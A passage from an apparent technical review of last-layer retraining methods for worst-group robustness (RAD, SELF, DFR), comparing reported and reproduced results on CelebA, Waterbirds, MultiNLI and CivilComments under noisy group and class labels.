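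Stromberg and colleagues say that RAD-UW beats SELF on CelebA "with much lower variance", based on the published SELF result of 83.0 ± 6.1. In their own implementation, SELF has the same spread as RAD-UW and almost the same accuracy. The published spread is probably larger because it includes differences between separately trained networks, while their implementation starts from stored features.

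RAD-UW beats SELF by 21 points on CivilComments, but the comparison uses one of SELF's weakest versions. The version that selects examples by disagreement with an early copy of the model reaches 79.1% there, and class-balanced retraining matches RAD-UW without trying to identify a minority. Stromberg and colleagues blame SELF's failure on its class balancing. This can't be the main cause, because SELF also balances the classes when it uses random examples, and then it reaches 80.5%. The more likely problem is that the weak version trains only on errors. RAD-UW also keeps all the other examples, which probably protects it whatever penalty the identification model has.

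On MultiNLI, RAD-UW beats Stromberg and colleagues' implementation of SELF but not SELF's published result of 72.2 ± 2.2, which they could not reproduce. They suggest that MultiNLI's weaker spurious correlation may be responsible, but this wouldn't explain why two implementations of the same method differ by eight points.

### Wrong group labels

RAD's main selling point is that it doesn't train on group labels, so errors in those labels can't affect its training. Stromberg and colleagues flipped the spurious attribute at random in 0% to 20% of the retraining examples and compared RAD-UW with group downsampling and group upweighting (worst-group accuracy in %):

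| Dataset | Method | 0% wrong | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Downsampling | 86.05 ± 0.84 | 84.05 ± 1.83 | 83.00 ± 1.17 | 78.83 ± 1.98 |
| | Upweighting | 86.11 ± 0.00 | 82.55 ± 0.67 | 82.39 ± 0.43 | 78.72 ± 0.96 |
| | RAD-UW | 83.51 ± 0.02 | 83.51 | 83.51 | 83.51 |
| MultiNLI | Downsampling | 73.19 ± 1.16 | 67.96 ± 1.14 | 65.94 ± 0.39 | 65.31 ± 0.13 |
| | Upweighting | 74.31 ± 0.07 | 69.21 ± 0.46 | 66.22 ± 0.24 | 65.87 ± 0.19 |
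| | RAD-UW | 68.53 ± 0.14 | 68.53 | 68.53 | 68.53 |
| Coloured MNIST | Downsampling | 95.73 ± 0.58 | 94.77 ± 0.46 | 94.26 ± 0.33 | 93.15 ± 0.41 |
| | Upweighting | 95.19 ± 0.00 | 94.60 ± 0.22 | 94.03 ± 0.22 | 93.12 ± 0.28 |
| | RAD-UW | 94.06 ± 0.15 | 94.06 | 94.06 | 94.06 |
| CivilComments | Downsampling | 80.66 ± 0.21 | 80.42 ± 0.24 | 81.14 ± 0.09 | 81.25 ± 0.17 |
| | Upweighting | 81.08 ± 0.01 | 80.96 ± 0.02 | 80.87 ± 0.01 | 80.73 ± 0.02 |
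| | RAD-UW | 81.57 ± 0.03 | 81.57 | 81.57 | 81.57 |

On Waterbirds, where the backgrounds are already balanced, downsampling stays near 92% and upweighting near 91%.

The drop is larger when the flips leave a larger share of wrongly labelled examples in the smallest group, as the theorem on wrong group labels predicts. After 10% of the attributes flip, only 17% of the MultiNLI examples labelled as entailments with a negation word really belong to that group. The figure is 36% for blond men in CelebA, 50% for the unusually coloured high digits in Coloured MNIST and 87% for toxic comments that mention no identity. The losses in accuracy follow the same order, from largest on MultiNLI to smallest on the toxic comments.

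The abstract says that RAD outperforms methods that use group labels "even with only 5% noise" on several datasets. At 5% noise, it beats both of these methods only on Waterbirds and CivilComments, where it was already slightly ahead with perfect labels. The caption of the results table says that RAD-UW wins on CelebA at 5% noise, but downsampling is still slightly ahead. RAD-UW first outperforms both methods at 10% noise on CelebA and MultiNLI, and at 15% on Coloured MNIST.

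These downsampling results come from single fits. DFR averages ten fits, which raises the Coloured MNIST result at 15% noise to 94.4%, slightly above RAD-UW. The CelebA results are less stable. At 10% noise, a second set of single fits gave 76.4%, compared with 83.0% in the main comparison. RAD-UW does better than both, but its lead is either half a point or seven points, depending on which set of fits is used.

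### Wrong class labels

RAD is much more sensitive to errors in the class labels. In the follow-up, Stromberg and colleagues flipped class labels at random in the retraining data. They compared RAD with group downsampling, which had correct attribute labels, and with a repaired version of RAD (worst-group accuracy in %):

| Dataset | Method | 0% wrong | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
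| CelebA | RAD | 83.9 | 81.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| | Repaired RAD | 83.9 | 83.2 | 82.3 | 79.5 |
| | Downsampling | 85.7 | 84.6 | 84.1 | 83.1 |
| Waterbirds | RAD | 91.2 | 79.3 | 50.7 | 19.5 |
| | Repaired RAD | 90.9 | 90.7 | 89.9 | 86.9 |
| | Downsampling | 92.3 | 89.5 | 86.9 | 78.1 |
| CivilComments | RAD | 81.0 | 79.3 | 77.5 | 54.4 |
| | Repaired RAD | 81.0 | 81.2 | 80.7 | 78.6 |
| | Downsampling | 79.7 | 80.2 | 81.2 | 81.2 |
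| Coloured MNIST | RAD | 93.4 | 89.6 | 89.5 | 88.8 |
| | Repaired RAD | 93.4 | 92.5 | 92.0 | 90.5 |
| | Downsampling | 95.4 | 94.2 | 94.4 | 93.3 |

Standard deviations are at most 2.4 points up to 20% noise and 3.6 points at 30%.

Wrong labels harm RAD at the marking step, where it marks the examples its identification model gets wrong and gives them extra weight. If a dark-haired woman is labelled "blond", a good identification model predicts "not blond", so RAD counts an error and gives the wrong label extra weight. Most mislabelled examples come from the majority, so they outnumber the real minority examples among those marked. A more accurate identification model doesn't solve the problem, because its predictions differ from the wrong labels more often. Stromberg and colleagues tried a loss function designed to tolerate wrong labels, but at 20% noise worst-group accuracy was still only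 46.5% on CelebA and 47.2% on Coloured MNIST.

Suppose a share p of the labels is wrong, and RAD marks exactly the mislabelled examples and multiplies their loss by c. Among similar images, the wrong labels outweigh the right ones when c is greater than (1 − p)/p, which is 9 at 10% noise, 4 at 20% and 2.3 at 30%. On CelebA and Waterbirds, the smallest factor that Stromberg and colleagues tried was 5, so by this estimate every factor they tried was too large at 20% noise. On CivilComments and Coloured MNIST they also tried 1 and 3, and RAD performed much better under noise. The collapse to 0% is therefore partly a result of the search range. With a factor of 1, RAD is plain retraining, which does poorly on CelebA but far better than 0%.

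An accuracy of exactly 0% in all ten runs also suggests that the final classifier gave everyone in some group the same wrong answer, as we would expect if the identification model called everyone "not blond". RAD would then mark everyone labelled "blond", including the 20% of non-blond people who are mislabelled. With an upweighting factor of 5 or more, the wrong labels would outweigh the right ones for non-blond people, while the labels for blond people would still strongly favour "blond", so the final classifier would call everyone blond. An identification model that recognised hair colour, or one that used gender, would be less likely to produce such a uniform failure.

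The penalty settings in the follow-up make it even less likely that the identification model selected gender. For CelebA, the follow-up gives a setting of 0.000616, taken from the original work. If this is the inverse penalty strength, as it was there, λ_ID is about 1,620. With the loss summed over half the validation set, a feature then needs a correlation of about 0.45 with the label to enter first, but a pure gender feature can reach at most 0.32. The follow-up's pseudocode instead multiplies the penalty by the setting itself, which would make the penalty negligible. With either penalty, training to the exact minimum would not produce a classifier that keeps gender but drops hair colour, though training may have stopped well before that point.

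The repair corrects the class labels before RAD uses them. It gives each example the most common label among its k nearest neighbours in the network's feature space. If all the neighbours truly belong to the same class and each label has an independent 20% chance of being wrong, a vote among 21 of them fails about once in a thousand cases. This works because the original network clusters examples by class. It would work less well for correcting group labels, since the groups within a class form less distinct clusters.

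The repaired version reaches 82.3% on CelebA at 20% noise and beats downsampling on Waterbirds at 10% noise and above. But Stromberg and colleagues added wrong labels only to the retraining data. They trained the network and tuned the settings on clean labels, and training on clean labels probably makes the network's clusters cleaner than they would be in practice.

SELF can fail even faster as label noise increases, because it keeps only the errors with the highest loss, which are the most likely to have wrong labels. On Waterbirds, 10% label noise reduced its worst-group accuracy from 92.8% to 7.6%. By avoiding group labels, these methods become more dependent on correct class labels.

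### Group labels are still needed for tuning

RAD fits its classifiers without group labels, but it needs correct ones for half of the validation set to tune its settings. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) separates methods that use group labels only for tuning and early stopping from methods that train on them. Both kinds require someone to know what the spurious attribute is.

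RAD uses correct group labels for tuning, which weakens the comparison under wrong group labels. The half of CelebA's validation set that it tunes on has about 91 correctly labeled blond men. LaBonte and colleagues reached 88.7% by retraining on 92 images from each group, with fixed settings. So the labels that RAD uses only for tuning may be more useful as training data, even if all the other group labels are wrong.

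Methods like RAD make more sense when the correctly labelled set is too small for training. Qiu and colleagues got nearly the full benefit of their method on Waterbirds by tuning it on five examples with group labels, while DFR trained on the same five did worse than the original network. On CelebA, DFR overtook their method as the number of labels grew. LaBonte and colleagues found that SELF kept more of its accuracy than DFR when both had only 1% of the usual group labels (6 examples on Waterbirds and 99 on CelebA).

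These results may not apply to RAD, which has many more settings to choose from. SELF with an early copy has 27 combinations of settings, compared with up to 2,000 for RAD-UW. A random sample of 99 CelebA images contains about one blond man on average, so many of those combinations would tie or score best by chance.

Ghaznavi and colleagues try to avoid using group labels in tuning as well. They use the original network's predictions to split the tuning data into parts that differ in how predictions relate to labels, then choose the k with the best accuracy on the worst part. On CelebA this gave 85.3 ± 0.4, at least as good as the 84.6 ± 1.6 from tuning with group labels. On Waterbirds it gave 88.4 ± 3.1, compared with 89.4 ± 0.3 with group labels. The method needs a strong spurious correlation. On datasets with such a correlation, the minority's share within a class differed between the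 parts by 28.7 percentage points on average. For the toxic class of CivilComments the difference was only 0.8 points, so Ghaznavi and colleagues don't apply the method there or on MultiNLI.

Methods that train on group labels still have an advantage when the labels are correct and cover the right attribute. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses group labels to train the whole network and reaches 91.4% on CelebA, about eight points above RAD-UW. Hill and colleagues argue that DFR is probably the upper limit for last-layer retraining without group labels, because the gains depend on how much the group balance improves.

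That limit may not hold when the labels leave out a spurious attribute. Ghaznavi and colleagues built a dataset with two spurious attributes and gave DFR labels for only one. When the unlabelled attribute, a colour, was 95% correlated with the class, DFR did far worse than a version with labels for both. Loss-based sampling did better than DFR, and better still when they tuned it without group labels. Selecting settings by accuracy on the labelled groups can favour a classifier that relies on the unlabelled attribute.
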